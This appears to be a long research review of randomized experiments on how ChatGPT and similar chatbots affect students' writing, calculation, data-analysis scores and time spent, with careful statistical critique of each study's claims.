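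The gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism. With o1-preview, the legal analysis also improved on three assignments. The evidence on accuracy was mixed for both tools, except that o1-preview made students more accurate when they analyzed a single document supplied with the assignment. Students' work contained 11 invented facts or sources with o1-preview and 3 with Vincent, across about 250 pieces for each tool. Needham (2025), in *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, reports that Vincent's count was about the same as that of students working without AI.

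Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement, the only contract in the set. Lawyers often start such agreements from standard templates, so there may have been little to improve. The trial could also have missed a gain as large as the one in Thailand, because only about 42 students did each assignment under each condition, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about ±0.43 SD. The trial shows that AI helped with several kinds of legal writing, but it is weak evidence that contracts are an exception.

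An earlier trial by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that law students worked much faster with GPT-4, but that it improved their legal analysis "only slightly and inconsistently".

### Why the effects differ so much

The writing results from the student experiments, from smallest to largest, are:

| Students | Tool | Task | Gain over the average score without AI |
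|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury | GPT-4o | Essay on an unfamiliar topic | 4% (0.17 SD) |
| Thailand | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | Short writing tasks in Thai | 8% (0.29 SD) |
| US law schools | Vincent AI | Four of six legal assignments | 8–15% |
| US law schools | o1-preview | Four of six legal assignments | 10–28% |
| Bocconi | GPT-4o | Marketing advice | 37% (about 1 SD) |

Percentage gains are only a rough guide because they depend on where a scale starts. The Bocconi scale started at 1, and the gain measured from there would be 67 percent.

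Chance could explain the difference between the Middlebury and Thailand results, but not the difference between either of them and the Bocconi result, where even the lower end of the interval is around 0.8 SD.

Some of that difference comes from how many students used the tool. About 90 percent of the Bocconi students with access said they had used it as instructed, compared with two-thirds at Middlebury. At Middlebury, the effect on essay quality was 0.17 SD for having access and 0.26 SD for using the tool, so accounting for use still leaves most of the difference.

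The way students used ChatGPT probably matters more. If every Middlebury student had had ChatGPT do the writing and gained the 0.54 SD of those who did, about half of the gap would disappear. This is speculative because nobody assigned students to one way of using it. A future experiment could tell some students to request only explanations and others to request a draft.

Differences between models can't explain why the effect was so much larger at Bocconi than at Middlebury. They may explain why law students' work improved with o1-preview and Vincent but hardly at all with GPT-4, a contrast Schwarcz and colleagues stress. But GPT-4 was tested in a separate trial, so the assignments and students may have differed too. The newer trial assigned tools at random and found larger gains with o1-preview than with Vincent, which shows that the choice of tool matters. The trial can't isolate which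 feature made the difference, because Vincent also came with legal sources and automatic prompts.

Language may also help explain why the results differ, but this too is conjecture. The estimated writing gain was larger in Thailand than at Middlebury, where students wrote in English, even though ChatGPT was weaker in Thai. At Bocconi, two of the three degree programs worked in English and the third in Italian, so any difference in effect between them could come from the program rather than the language.

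It should also matter whether a student can paste the whole task into a prompt. The Bocconi case included all the necessary facts, so a student could copy it into ChatGPT and get usable advice. Law students' one clear gain in accuracy came on an assignment built around a single document, which fits this idea. But Middlebury students could also paste in their essay question, and some did. An easily pasted task evidently isn't enough if students have reasons to write the essay themselves. None of these experiments varied this feature while keeping the rest of the task the same.

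Bocconi students also had more room to improve. Without ChatGPT they averaged 2.24 on a scale from 1 to 5, in a subject they had only begun to study. Middlebury students already averaged 6.19 out of 10, with an introductory text and the web to help them. This may be an important part of the explanation, but no one has tested it.

The match between the rubric and what ChatGPT writes has better support than most of these explanations, mainly because the reasoning training at Bocconi changed the answers without raising the scores. It can't fully explain the results, since graders of the legal work looked for much the same qualities as those at Middlebury and found larger gains. Researchers could test it properly without recruiting new students. They could have new graders mark the Bocconi answers for originality and use of the facts in the case, and the Middlebury essays for the number of distinct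 points they make, then see how much the effects of ChatGPT change.

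## Calculation and data analysis tasks

Experiments on quantitative work have found opposite effects of ChatGPT on scores. Economics students in Thailand scored 0.57 SD higher on mathematics and data analysis with it, while university students in South Korea scored about half an SD lower on mathematics. Both groups used early versions of ChatGPT, so the difference probably comes at least partly from what the students asked it to do and what they did with its answers.

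### From the question to the answer

Suppose a student has data on 200 workers and must test whether an extra year of schooling goes with higher wages among people with the same work experience. Errors can occur when the student turns the question into a prompt, when ChatGPT answers, when the student checks the answer, and when the student runs the code or copies out the result.

A student's prompt may leave out something the analysis needs. If the student asks only for "Stata code to regress wages on schooling", ChatGPT can supply exactly that, but the code won't control for work experience. People who stay in school longer have had less time to gain experience, so this regression would probably understate the effect of schooling on wages.

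ChatGPT can also get a well-posed question wrong. Say the correct regression uses the logarithm of wages and gives a coefficient of 0.08 for schooling, with a standard error of 0.03. Dividing the coefficient by its standard error gives 2.67, which is above the cutoff of about 1.97, so the result is statistically significant. The coefficient means that each additional year of schooling is associated with wages about 8 percent higher. If ChatGPT divides incorrectly and reports 1.67, the result will appear insignificant. It could also divide correctly but misinterpret the 0.08 as eight cents an hour.

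A student who knows where the 2.67 comes from can find the error in seconds with a calculator, but one who doesn't would probably miss it because the paragraph around it is fluent.

Running code reveals only some of its mistakes. Stata stops with an error message if ChatGPT has misspelled a variable name. But if the data file uses 99 to mark workers whose schooling is unknown, and the code doesn't exclude them, Stata treats them as having 99 years of schooling and produces wrong results without warning. Mora (2025), in *Assesing ChatGPT's ability to detect and correct programming errors in Stata do-files*, warns that language models often make mistakes that sound confident and plausible.

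### Lower mathematics scores in South Korea

In *From Helping Hand to Stumbling Block*, Kim and Moon (2024) recruited 349 students from a wide range of subjects at Sungkyunkwan and Yonsei universities. In September and October 2023, they randomly assigned 181 students to work with ChatGPT and 168 to work without it. Each laptop screen showed the test questions on the right half and either ChatGPT or Google on the left. Kim and Moon told the ChatGPT group to use it actively, rather than only giving them access.

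Every student did a reading and writing task and was randomly assigned one other task, in either mathematics or computational thinking. Students had up to 20 minutes for each task. The mathematics questions covered everyday problems such as fruit prices, bank interest and unemployment rates. For computational thinking, students wrote out the steps of a simple program in plain language and completed flowcharts. Three experts marked the answers, and the top fifth of each group earned twice as much as the bottom fifth.

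Kim and Moon published the study in *Applied Economics Letters* in October 2025, two years after the sessions. The 2024 version shows the average scores only in a chart, but one can estimate the effects from the p-values. In mathematics, p = 0.002 means that the two averages were about 3.14 standard errors apart. If half of each group took the mathematics task, the standard error was √(1/90 + 1/84), or 0.152 SD, and the difference was about 0.48 SD. The same calculation for all three tasks gives:

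| Task | p-value | Approximate effect of ChatGPT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 0.138 | +0.16 SD | −0.05 to 0.37 |
| Mathematics | 0.002 | −0.48 SD | −0.78 to −0.18 |
| Computational thinking | 0.544 | 0.09 SD, direction not stated | 0.30 to either side |

The fall in mathematics is too large to dismiss as chance. The result for computational thinking does not establish that there was no change, because it is consistent with an effect of almost 0.4 SD in one direction.

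In reading and writing, the two groups' average scores did not differ significantly, but their score distributions did, though barely (p = 0.049). Scores between roughly the 40th and 95th percentiles were higher in the ChatGPT group. Kim and Moon conclude that students of intermediate ability benefited. But the groups contained different students, and the percentiles rank the ChatGPT group by scores earned with ChatGPT, so a student in the middle of that group might have been near the bottom without it.

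### Did wrong answers fool the weaker students?

Kim and Moon attribute the lower mathematics scores to weaker students, who they think couldn't tell ChatGPT's convincing mistakes from correct answers. One test question shows how this could happen. Students had to calculate what 30 million won would grow to in two years at 7 percent simple interest and at 5 percent compound interest. The correct amounts are 34.2 million and 33.075 million. One wrong option gives 34.2 million and 34.347 million, the second of which comes from compounding at 7 percent instead of 5. If ChatGPT used 7 percent for both calculations, its answer would match that option, so the list of options would give the student no reason to suspect a mistake.

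The study doesn't show that weaker students fell for more of these mistakes, because Kim and Moon report neither an earlier mathematics test nor any results by ability. Students ranked their own strengths in the three areas when they signed up. That ranking shows whether a student feels better at mathematics than at writing, but it is weak evidence of how they compare with other students.

There is also little evidence about ChatGPT's mistakes. Kim and Moon asked GPT-3.5 the same question twice on one day in January 2024, months after the sessions, and got one wrong answer and one right one. They say in a footnote that ChatGPT answered every test question correctly when they used suitable prompts. Students could therefore have got correct answers from ChatGPT, but probably not all of them did.

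In a survey after the tasks, only 6.8 percent of the ChatGPT group, or about 12 students, said they had reworded a question, checked that the answer was correct and then submitted it. This suggests that many students simply copied answers, but the figure would exclude students who pasted in a question unchanged and then checked the answer.

Other factors could also explain the fall in scores. Students had 20 minutes for eight mathematics questions, one of which used the temperatures of 17 regions shown on a map. Typing all of these into ChatGPT takes time that a student with a calculator could spend on the answer. The comparison group had Google, whose search bar also works as a reliable calculator. Kim and Moon could have used chat logs to check which students received wrong answers and submitted them, but they cleared each account's history before the next session.

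### Stata commands and arithmetic

Nakavachara and colleagues gave the Thai students a different kind of quantitative work, asking them to plot data, create variables, run regressions, test hypotheses and derive equations. An economics student often knows which regression a question calls for but has forgotten the command. Once ChatGPT supplies the command, Stata does the arithmetic and flags many mistakes.

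The Korean questions mostly required methods that students learn at school and an exact numerical answer. ChatGPT could help less if a student remembered the method, and no error message appeared when a number was wrong. This difference could explain why the two effects have opposite signs. Their intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to be the reason.

It remains a conjecture that the gain came from the Stata commands, because the Thai study's tables give one score for all the quantitative tasks instead of separate scores for Stata and equations. Individual results also varied widely. On a ten-point scale, one student scored 8.75 points higher with ChatGPT and another scored 7.5 points lower.

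The results may also depend on which model students used. Knowledge at Wharton describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey where an interface similar to ChatGPT-4 improved performance in mathematics practice. Some of the Thai students may also have had access to GPT-4, while Kim and Moon's example of a mistake came from GPT-3.5.

### Checking is hard even with a warning

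Some experiments test only the checking step by giving students a finished answer to correct. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI May Harm More Than Help B-School Students, Study Shows* describes one by Brian Hill, a professor at the business school HEC Paris. Each of 49 students answered one case study alone and corrected ChatGPT's answer to another. They did considerably worse when correcting, even though Hill had warned them that ChatGPT had done badly on a similar assignment. The tasks were case studies, not calculations, but the result suggests that a general warning doesn't help much if students can't find the particular mistake.

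In *Are LLM-based Chatbots Good Enough to Support Computer Science Students*, Stamatakis, Gavali and colleagues (2026) had master's students in Germany take the same multiple-choice test twice. Some saw GPT-4o's answers and explanations only on the second attempt. In a course on visual data analysis, GPT-4o scored 18 out of 20, more than most students. The 11 students who saw its answers on the second attempt improved from 16.2 to 17.1, while the 15 who never saw them went from 15.9 to 16.1.

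In a computer vision course, GPT-4o scored 27 out of 32, while students working alone averaged over 29. Of the nine students who saw its answers on the second attempt, none improved and two did worse. With such small groups, neither pattern was statistically significant in the main analysis. Both would be expected if students move toward the chatbot's answers whether or not those answers are more accurate than their own. In the data analysis course, students' agreement with GPT-4o rose from 64 to 81 percent once they could see its answers.

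Students who use a chatbot freely don't seem to question it very often. Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, examined 67 chats from a probability and statistics course at the University of Tehran. Raters found signs of critical checking in 30 percent of the chats by students who used the model freely, and in 41 percent of those by students who followed guidance on using it to learn. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the chats wouldn't show whether anyone checked an answer on paper.

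Neither free nor guided use clearly improved the Tehran students' practice scores. But the analysis included only 37 students in three groups, and Amanlou and colleagues balanced the groups by hand instead of assigning students at random.

### Who should run the analysis?

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Data Analysis*, Dhokotera, Joubert and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of using ChatGPT to analyze data. They randomized 31 students and staff at the Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute in Basel. One group worked in Stata or R and asked ChatGPT for help. The other uploaded the data to ChatGPT, which wrote and ran the code itself. The researchers had also planned a group without ChatGPT but dropped it because too few people took part, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT helped.

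Participants had 45 minutes to analyze simulated health data. Those who left the analysis to ChatGPT averaged 9.4 out of 17, and those who used Stata or R averaged 8.5. The interval for the difference runs from −2.2 to 4.1 points, so either method could have a large advantage. More people in the ChatGPT group rated themselves as advanced programmers, and the small difference in scores disappeared after adjusting for participants' characteristics. The ChatGPT group finished sooner, in 38 minutes on average instead of 45.

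The two groups made different mistakes. People who uploaded their data produced better charts and simple tables, while those in Stata or R more often chose the right statistical model and correctly accounted for other influences on health. Four of the 15 people using Stata or R made no mistakes that led to a wrong result, compared with one of the 15 who relied on ChatGPT alone. A gap this large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Overall, 25 of the 30 people who submitted an analysis made at least one such mistake, even though all had training or experience in statistics and access to ChatGPT.

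One participant noticed that ChatGPT had presented a raw regression coefficient as an odds ratio in an analysis of how smoking relates to lung disease. No association corresponds to a coefficient of 0 but an odds ratio of 1. A coefficient of 0.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.65, meaning higher odds of disease. Even if the coefficient is calculated correctly, anyone who reads 0.5 as the odds ratio will wrongly conclude that smoking halves the odds.

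### A semester of operations research in Budapest

In spring 2025, Benedek and Sziklai ran an experiment in their own operations research course at Corvinus University of Budapest (*Impact of AI Tools on Learning Outcomes*, 2025). Operations research uses mathematics to plan things like deliveries and production, and students had to turn a business problem into equations and solve them in Python. The researchers randomly selected about half of the students, drawing within each seminar group, and allowed them to use AI in class and in exams. The rest took their exams in an offline computer lab, with notes and other saved material.

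On the first midterm, the AI group averaged 12.6 points out of 18 and the offline group averaged 10.9. On the second, the averages were 11.5 and 5.9. These gaps probably overstate what a chatbot adds, because the offline group had no web access either. In the experiments in Thailand and South Korea, students without ChatGPT could still search online.

Resentment may also have widened the second gap. Benedek and Sziklai gave extra points to whichever group did worse, to equalize the averages, but many students still found the arrangement unfair. Some complained to the press, and one appealed to Hungary's State Secretary for Higher Education. Shortly before the exam period, the university merged the groups and let everyone use AI in the final exam. The gap then disappeared, with the former offline group averaging 41.5 points out of 54 and the AI group 40.5.

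Everyone also took a true-or-false test on paper, without AI. The AI group got 30.1 of the 50 questions right and the former offline group 27.7, while guessing would give 25 on average. Benedek and Sziklai say that neither result differs significantly from guessing, but they compare each group's average with the spread of scores for a single guesser. The average of 46 guessers would rarely be more than about one point from 25, so both groups knew some of the material, though not much.

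Benedek and Sziklai conclude that uncontrolled AI use lowered students' knowledge by 20 to 40 percentage points compared with earlier years. The randomized comparison does not support this, because the AI group did slightly better on the paper test. The exams in earlier years were also different, and the late merger gave the offline group a reason to stop studying.

By contrast, a much larger trial found gains from AI tools that teachers design themselves. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in courses such as statistics, regression and optimization. In classes that used these tools, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD.

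### Better models and unclear questions

Wrong arithmetic is a much smaller problem than it was in 2023 because ChatGPT can now write and run code to do calculations, as it did in Basel, instead of predicting the digits. Benedek and Sziklai saw that AI models were too weak to replace studying for their course in 2022/23 but could almost guarantee a passing grade by spring 2025.

Stamatakis and colleagues tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on 70 questions from the data analysis course. Averaged over six versions of the prompt, GPT-4o answered 54 percent of the questions entirely correctly and GPT-5.2 answered 58 percent. When the prompts included the relevant lecture slides, these figures rose to 69 and 85 percent. Adding the slides improved the results more than switching to the newer model did, but students have to think to include them. Both models have since been superseded, so current models may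 need less help.

Better arithmetic doesn't make an ambiguous question clear. One Korean question, in the English translation, asks for "the ratio of male to female unemployment", which could refer to the number of unemployed people or the unemployment rate. The table implies 466,000 unemployed men and 427,000 unemployed women, a ratio of 1.09, which suggests that men were worse off. But more men than women were in the labor force, and the ratio of the two unemployment rates is 0.76, which suggests that women were.

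Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, tested 11 models on this kind of problem. In one task, a child-welfare hotline wants to predict which children will be at risk if it does not investigate. Its records show whether anyone reported each child again, but the hotline investigated some cases, and the help that followed may have prevented another report. A prediction based on all the records could therefore label children as low-risk when they were safe only because of that help. One remedy is to use only the cases that nobody investigated, provided that the records include the factors that guided the hotline's decisions.

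Five models available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, wrote suitable code in 23 percent of attempts at this task. Their success rate was 2 percent on a similar task for health care and 78 percent on one for a job-training program. The prompts did not specify exactly what to predict, so some of the unsuitable code was a reasonable answer to a different question. When Zhang and Coston added a plain description of how past decisions affected the outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the models got 448 of 450 attempts right. Six older models got 51 to 57 percent right with the same description.

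With the newest models, the explanation often described the problem but the code did not correct for it. This happened in 57 percent of the child-welfare attempts with the shortest prompt, where the problem was that past decisions affect the records. A student who runs the code without reading the explanation would miss the problem.

People with far more training also tend to go along with an AI model's choices. Zhang and Coston cite a randomized study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, who gave AI agents arbitrary preferences, such as which outcome to measure and which population to study. Expert analysts followed their agent's preference in 86 percent of these choices. Students in a first econometrics course are unlikely to be more independent than these experts.

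## Time limits and time spent

Students in Thailand finished a minute or two sooner with ChatGPT, but the 20-minute limit on their sessions probably made the measured difference smaller. A time limit can also change how much ChatGPT raises scores, because students without it may run out of time. The Thai experiment used only one session length, so it can't show whether the effect on scores depends on the time available. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment that gave American adults either 10 or 30 minutes.

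### Minutes saved in Thailand

Nakavachara and colleagues recorded how long each student worked before handing in. The averages, in minutes, were:

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Average saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 19.19 | 17.46 | 1.73 | 1.11 to 2.35 |
| Mathematics and data analysis | 18.26 | 17.27 | 0.99 | 0.47 to 1.51 |

The intervals are calculated from the SDs of the time differences (3.43 and 2.90 minutes), as for the scores. Both exclude zero, but the savings are modest, at 9 and 5 percent. The professionals in Noy and Zhang's study saved 10 minutes out of 27, or 37 percent. Time differences also varied widely among students. One Thai student finished the writing tasks 13 minutes sooner with ChatGPT, and another took 9 minutes longer.

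The uneven group sizes affect these figures too. Most students had ChatGPT for set A, so if set A was quicker, the figures overstate the time ChatGPT saved. For the writing interval to reach zero, set A would have to take almost four minutes less than set B. The 20-minute limit almost rules that out, because students without ChatGPT averaged over 19 minutes and nobody could exceed 20. For the quantitative tasks, a difference of 1.6 minutes would be enough, so that saving is less certain.

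### What the time limit hides

Students could hand in early, but at 20 minutes they had to submit whatever they had. In the writing session without ChatGPT, the 121 students left only 98 minutes unused in total, and 11 of those came from one student who stopped after 9 minutes. If the researchers recorded whole minutes, as the published minimums and maximums suggest, at least 33 students used all 20 minutes. The true number is probably much higher, because this minimum assumes that all the other early finishers stopped exactly one minute before the end.

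A student who reaches the limit might have needed 21 minutes or 40, and the record is the same. Suppose ChatGPT cuts the time that each of three students needs by a third:

| | Needs without ChatGPT | Needs with ChatGPT | Recorded without | Recorded with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 18 | 12 | 18 | 12 |
| Student B | 24 | 16 | 20 | 16 |
| Student C | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 24 | 16 | 19.3 | 16 |

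ChatGPT saves these students 8 minutes on average, but the recorded saving is only 3.3 minutes. Although Student C seems to have saved no time, she finishes the task with ChatGPT and only two-thirds of it without, so the time she saves raises her score instead. Some of the score gains in Thailand may have arisen this way.

The spread of the Thai writing times fits this explanation. Their SD was 1.62 minutes without ChatGPT and 3.09 with it, as expected if the limit bunched students together and ChatGPT let some finish well before it. The bunching also makes SDs a poor unit for comparing time savings. The 1.73 minutes saved, divided by the SD of 1.62, gives an effect of 1.07 SD. That is larger than the 0.8 SD among Noy and Zhang's professionals, even though they saved almost six times as many minutes.

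The same problem affects the Basel trial, where people using Stata or R averaged the full 45 minutes allowed. Without the limit, the 7-minute saving from leaving the analysis to ChatGPT would probably have been larger.

In the quantitative sessions, some students may have handed in their work early because they were stuck. One student working without ChatGPT stopped after 5 minutes, and scores in these sessions were very low. If access to ChatGPT led such students to keep working, it helped them but made them slower, which would reduce the average time saved.

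### Paying for speed

The Thai pay scheme rewarded speed as well as scores. A student might have a draft worth 6 points after 15 minutes and be able to raise it to 6.5 by working the five minutes left. If each point paid 20 baht and each minute saved paid 5, she would gain 10 baht for the extra half point but lose 25 for the time, so she would hand in the draft. If only points counted, she would keep working. The same help from ChatGPT would seem to save five minutes under the first scheme and to improve the essay under the second. Nakavachara and colleagues don't state the actual rates, so it is hard to judge how strongly the pay favored speed.

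The Middlebury students had almost no reason to hurry. Contractor and Reyes did not pay them for speed and disabled the session's exit button for the first 50 minutes. Students who finished early went to a virtual waiting room and could browse the web.

In these conditions, where students gained nothing by stopping sooner, access to ChatGPT hardly changed the average time spent on the 35-minute learning phase, with an interval from 1.5 minutes shorter to 1.1 minutes longer. This is good evidence that students with access didn't stop much sooner, but little evidence of whether they could have.

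### Less writing and more reading at Middlebury

In a survey right after the learning phase, Middlebury students without AI reported spending 53 percent of the phase on writing, which included taking notes, organizing and editing, and 44 percent on reading and searching. Access to ChatGPT lowered the reported share for writing by 5.3 percentage points (p = 0.028) and raised the share for reading and searching by 4.4 points (p = 0.050).

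The shift amounts to a little under two minutes per student. Time spent drafting fell the most and time spent editing rose, perhaps because students were revising text that ChatGPT had written. These figures rely on students' memories of how they divided half an hour, so small differences between activities may not mean much.

How students used ChatGPT seems to matter for time as well as scores. Those who had it do the work spent 8 percent less time overall, and 17 percent less time reading and searching, than those who asked it for explanations and feedback. However, students who wanted to finish quickly may have been more likely to have it do the work.

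Contractor and Reyes think total time didn't change because there was little else to do in the lab. In ordinary coursework, a student who finishes an essay an hour sooner can spend that hour on another course, a job or sleep. They therefore describe their results as learning per unit of time, and warn that AI could still reduce learning if students use it to study less.

### When a chatbot makes writing slower

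Without a strict limit, students may even take longer with a chatbot. For *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), Christenson, de Langis and colleagues asked 24 University of Minnesota students to write at least 300 words on whether students should choose subjects that interest them over ones likely to lead to jobs. The consent form mentioned about 30 minutes, but the instructions allowed students as much time as they needed. Everyone received a $10 gift card, regardless of how fast or well they wrote.

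The researchers randomly assigned eight students to each of three groups. The first group had no chatbot. The second could send up to three prompts to a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and received only general guidance, in replies of under 100 words. The third had no limit on prompts or reply length.

| Access | Minutes | Words | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 329 | 88.7% |
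| Limited | 27.8 | 439 | 88.4% |
| Unlimited | 30.4 | 383 | 89.4% |

Students with unlimited access took the longest, and their grades were hardly any better. Part of the extra time went into longer essays. Students with limited access wrote a third more words than those without a chatbot, at about the same speed. The unlimited group wrote more slowly than either, perhaps because reading replies and deciding what to keep takes time.

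The instructions also barred even students with unlimited access from pasting in the essay question or asking for a complete essay, the fastest way to use a chatbot. The chatbot didn't remember earlier prompts, which confused students who asked follow-up questions. Some students would probably have finished much sooner with ordinary ChatGPT and no such rules.

With eight students per group, the differences in time may be due to chance. If writing times had a standard deviation of 8 minutes, for example, the margin of error for a difference between two groups would be almost 9 minutes, more than any of the gaps in the table. Christenson and colleagues therefore present the figures as descriptive. Chance could also explain their more striking result, that five of the eight students with limited access would submit the essay as their own work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access.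 A gap that large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

*Rethinking Search* (2025) also found that a chatbot can add time when students use it with a search engine. University students solving academic problems took about 19 minutes with GPT alone, 24 with Google alone and 30 with both. Those who used both were the most accurate. Students with access to ChatGPT in Thailand and at Middlebury could also search the web, so some may have spent the time it saved checking its answers.

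### Ten minutes or thirty

To test whether the effect of LLM access on scores depends on the time available, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) varied both access and the time limit in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. They recruited 393 adults in the United States through Prolific. Only 31 were aged 18 to 24, so this was not a student sample, although the task resembled a short piece of coursework.

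Participants played city council members. A company that had contaminated the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had to write an essay explaining whether to accept, using seven documents that included a leaked cost estimate, a campaign pamphlet and an irrelevant interview with the company's founder.

Zhi and colleagues randomly assigned participants 10 or 30 minutes. People in a pilot without a time limit had taken 20 minutes on average, so 10 minutes was tight and 30 was ample. Participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot, loaded with all seven documents, for the first third of the session, the last third, the whole session, or not at all. They earned a flat $4 for the shorter study or $8 for the longer one, with no bonus for speed or quality.

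Essays earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of whether a source was trustworthy. They lost a point for each fabrication, writing error or repetition. A language model did the grading, and one of the researchers checked 100 essays and mostly agreed with it. The average scores, adjusted for participants' experience with chatbots and their attitudes, were as follows, with standard errors in parentheses:

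| Chatbot available | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 (0.47) | 4.51 (0.41) | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 (0.41) | 4.71 (0.41) | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 (0.41) | 5.77 (0.42) | 3.91 |
| Never | 2.75 (0.41) | 5.76 (0.41) | 3.01 |

People who had the chatbot from the start scored highest when they had 10 minutes and lowest when they had 30. An interaction test checks whether the differences between the four kinds of access are the same at both time limits. If they are, the test's F statistic should be close to 1. Here F(3, 381) was 6.39, and a value that large would occur less than once in a thousand experiments if the time limit didn't change the effect of access.

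The comparisons between individual groups are much less clear. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Zhi and colleagues found only two significant differences in essay scores between kinds of access, both at 10 minutes. People with access only in the first third of the time (p < 0.01) or throughout (p < 0.05) scored higher than people with access only in the last third. Neither group scored significantly higher than people with no chatbot. At 30 minutes, no two groups differed significantly, so the experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot lowered scores when people had more time.

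The experiment gives good reason to think that the benefit shrinks with more time. The groups most like those in the student experiments had the chatbot either throughout or not at all. Compared with no access, access throughout raised the average score by 0.74 points (about 0.25 SD) at 10 minutes and lowered it by 1.05 points (about 0.36 SD) at 30. The difference between these two effects is 1.79 points, with an interval from about 0.2 to 3.4. This interval doesn't account for the other comparisons one could have chosen, but it agrees with the interaction test.

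### Why extra time helped some people more

Zhi and colleagues suggest that people anchored on the chatbot's early answers. Someone who starts with a summary may settle on its arguments and look for few others, no matter how much time is left.

The researchers counted the valid arguments in each essay that had not appeared in the chatbot's replies. People who had 30 minutes instead of 10 made 2.10 more of these arguments if they had no chatbot and 1.80 more if they got access late, but only 0.28 more with early access and 0.07 more with access throughout. In the longer sessions, people without a chatbot opened an average of 3.63 of the documents while writing, compared with 2.42 for people who had it throughout. Afterward, people without a chatbot remembered the main ideas of about three documents, while those who had it throughout remembered the main ideas of about two.

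The count of new arguments is weaker evidence than it seems because it excludes any valid argument that appeared in the chatbot's replies, even if the person also thought of it themselves. In the 30-minute sessions, people with access throughout saw an average of 6.73 such arguments. A longer conversation therefore leaves fewer arguments that can count, even if people think just as hard. The data on document views don't have this problem and support the same conclusion.

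Flat pay is another possible explanation. A person using a chatbot who had a respectable draft after 10 minutes had little reason to improve it, while a person without a chatbot was still writing. A student whose grade depends on the essay might spend the remaining 20 minutes improving it.

In the longer sessions, people who wrote first and then consulted the chatbot made about as many arguments as those who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight of them had argued only against the company's offer before the chatbot became available, then added about two arguments in favor.

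### From 20 minutes to several days

The Thai sessions lasted 20 minutes but probably resembled the 10-minute condition more than the 30-minute one. The effect of a time limit depends on how much time people need, and many Thai students used the full 20 minutes. With a longer limit, students without ChatGPT could have finished their summaries or looked up the Stata commands, and the score difference might have been smaller.

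Students in the Middlebury experiment had more time, and ChatGPT had little effect on their essay scores. This fits the pattern but supports it only weakly, because the experiment differed in many other ways. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, a small group given a fixed 15 minutes per task gained about as much as the others.

Students without ChatGPT have far more chance to catch up on an assignment that takes days than in a 20-minute session. A 20-minute limit also caps how long they can work, so an experiment can't measure all the time ChatGPT would save. Experiments with such short sessions are therefore likely to overstate how much ChatGPT raises scores on longer assignments and to understate how many minutes it saves. The effect on scores is less certain, because longer assignments may also include work that students couldn't do alone in any amount of time.

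The reversal at 30 minutes does not establish that ChatGPT lowers grades on coursework when students have a week. They can return to the sources or write a draft before they open ChatGPT, and people who worked in roughly that order scored as well as those who never had a chatbot. But students may not choose that order or use the extra time. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment by Melumad and Yun in which people wrote gardening advice after using either a language model or a search engine. Those who used the language model spent less time on the task and wrote sparser advice.

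## Which students gain: prior grades and self-rated skills

In data from Thailand and Denmark, students with lower marks gained more from ChatGPT on the work they handed in, and stronger students may have gained little or nothing. Researchers in both countries reported that ChatGPT made strong students' work worse, but their data don't support that claim. At Middlebury, where researchers measured gains on a quiz taken without ChatGPT, the students with the lowest grades seem to have gained least.

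### Grades, skills and ChatGPT use in Thailand

Nakavachara and colleagues used a regression to find out which students had larger score differences. It estimates how much more students gained if they were one point higher on one characteristic and the same on all the others. It also adjusts for sex, year of study and which of the four groups a student was in, so unequal task sets shouldn't distort the results much. The estimates, in points out of 10 with standard errors in parentheses, were:

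| One point more of | Change in writing gain | Change in quantitative gain |
|---|---|---|
| Econometrics grade | −0.54 (0.30) | −0.65 (0.58) |
| GPAX | 0.85 (0.74) | −0.16 (1.15) |
| Self-rated reading | −0.20 (0.26) | 0.10 (0.45) |
| Self-rated writing | 0.03 (0.25) | 0.19 (0.42) |
| Self-rated mathematics | −0.08 (0.21) | −0.23 (0.37) |
| Self-rated digital skills | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.70 (0.40) |

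Only two of these twelve estimates are significant even at the lenient 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about one. Students with higher econometrics grades gained less in writing (interval from −1.12 to 0.05), and students who rated their digital skills higher gained more on the quantitative tasks (−0.09 to 1.49).

Weekly ChatGPT use made no significant difference, whether the cutoff for a regular user was 30 minutes, one hour or two hours. This is weak evidence against an effect of practice, because only 18 students used ChatGPT for two hours or more a week. Their quantitative gain was 1.2 points smaller than that of similar students, with a standard error of 1.0.

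In the regression by Nakavachara and colleagues, students with higher econometrics grades had a smaller writing gain from using ChatGPT. The paper concludes that these students did worse when they used it, which the regression does not show. The average econometrics grade was 3.00 and the average writing gain was 0.43 points. For a student with a grade of 4.00 who is average in everything else, the predicted gain is 0.43 − 0.54, or −0.11 points, which is close to zero. The interval around this prediction runs from roughly −0.8 to 0.6, so the data are compatible with a moderate gain or loss for top students.

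Even that prediction may be too pessimistic, because few students with top marks in econometrics are average in everything else. A student with a 4.00 in econometrics and a GPAX of 3.99, the highest in the sample, has a predicted gain of

0.43 − 0.54 + 0.85 × (3.99 − 3.32) = 0.46 points

which is about the same as the average student's. The GPAX coefficient is too uncertain for anyone to take this figure literally. But it does show that the negative coefficient describes students who are better at econometrics than at their other courses, and not the best students in general.

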